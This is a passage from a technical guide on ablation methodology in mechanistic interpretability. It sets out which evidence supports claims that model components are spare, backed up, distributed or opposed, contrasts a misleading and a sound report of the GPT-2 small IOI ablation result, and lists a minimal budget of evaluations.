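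The unit of ablation also affects the result. Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the selected connections with keeping every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one selected. The second method raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so researchers should report exactly which components and connections they kept.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

The common claims about redundancy need different evidence, and a single removal curve is enough for none of them except sometimes the first.

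| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| "Not needed on these prompts" | With everything else on, ablating the whole set changes the score by less than a margin chosen in advance, and so does every value in the confidence interval | A larger change, overall or in one kind of prompt |
| "Spare" | The same result with other groups off, with several replacement values and on other tasks | A loss that appears only after another component is off |
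| "Backed up" | Both groups support the answer, and ablating the second lowers the logit difference more once the first is off. Ablating matched random groups first doesn't have this effect | The second group's effect stays the same or shrinks |
| "Distributed" | Ablating a large set destroys the behaviour, but no small set does, even in a greedy search for the most damaging removals | A short list of components whose ablation removes most of the behaviour |
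| "Opposed" | With the other components' outputs frozen, ablating the component raises the correct answer's lead on new prompts, whichever answer is correct | The rise disappears when the other outputs are frozen, or occurs for only one answer |

The margin in the first row matters because a non-significant change can still be large. On the 80 shuffled questions in *Deneb-Vritra*, the interval around the baseline extends about ten points either way, so a test of that size could miss a substantial loss. Makou and colleagues address this by reporting that their test had an 80% chance of detecting a same-group advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

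Gong and colleagues' IOI study contains most of the evidence needed to use the term "backed up", including the comparison with matched groups of heads. Stöhr and colleagues' models show why "distributed" needs care, so it helps to say whether the term refers to removing the components or to keeping them.

### Two reports of the IOI result

A weak report could use correct figures and still mislead:

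> GPT-2 small is highly redundant on the IOI task. Ablating all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, less than ablating the 26 heads in the circuit (4.75). The model therefore recovers as the ablation continues, and the other 118 heads are spare.

A sound report of the same experiment would be only a little longer:

Ablation replaced each head's output with its output on a matched prompt about other people. Over 1,000 prompt pairs, ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44, and ablating all 144 lowered it by 3.68 (95% margins of about 0.15). With only the circuit heads ablated, the wrong name gets a higher logit than the right one. Ablating the other heads as well removes this gap but doesn't restore the right answer. The other heads support the right answer when the circuit is intact, so they are not spare. The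 experiment covers one task and one replacement value, and doesn't identify which of the 118 heads contribute to the wrong name's higher logit.

The most important addition is the loss of 1.44, which takes a single extra run and contradicts the word "spare".

### What to keep on a small budget

Some of the checklist requires no extra computing. The experimenter can write down the ranking rule, tie rule and margin beforehand, save the score for every prompt, and keep separate prompts for ranking and testing. For GPT-2 small, the most useful measurements on the test prompts are:

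1. The intact and fully ablated scores (2 evaluations).
2. The ranked order, its reverse and five random orders, each at 11 widely spaced sizes (77).
3. The single and joint effects of the group in the conclusion, assuming it has 11 heads (12).
4. The ranked curve and the floor with a second replacement value (12).

This takes 103 evaluations, plus 144 to rank the heads by the effect of ablating each one alone. Testing a claim that eight of those heads back up the other three needs nine more, one with the three ablated and one for each of the eight with the three still ablated. Greedy orders, Shapley values, searches over every pair and measurements after every removal can be left for later.

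If even this is too much, four evaluations still test one group for necessity and sufficiency: the intact model, only the group off, everything off except the group, and everything off. They can show that the group isn't needed on these prompts, but not that it is spare, because none of them turns off only some of the other components.
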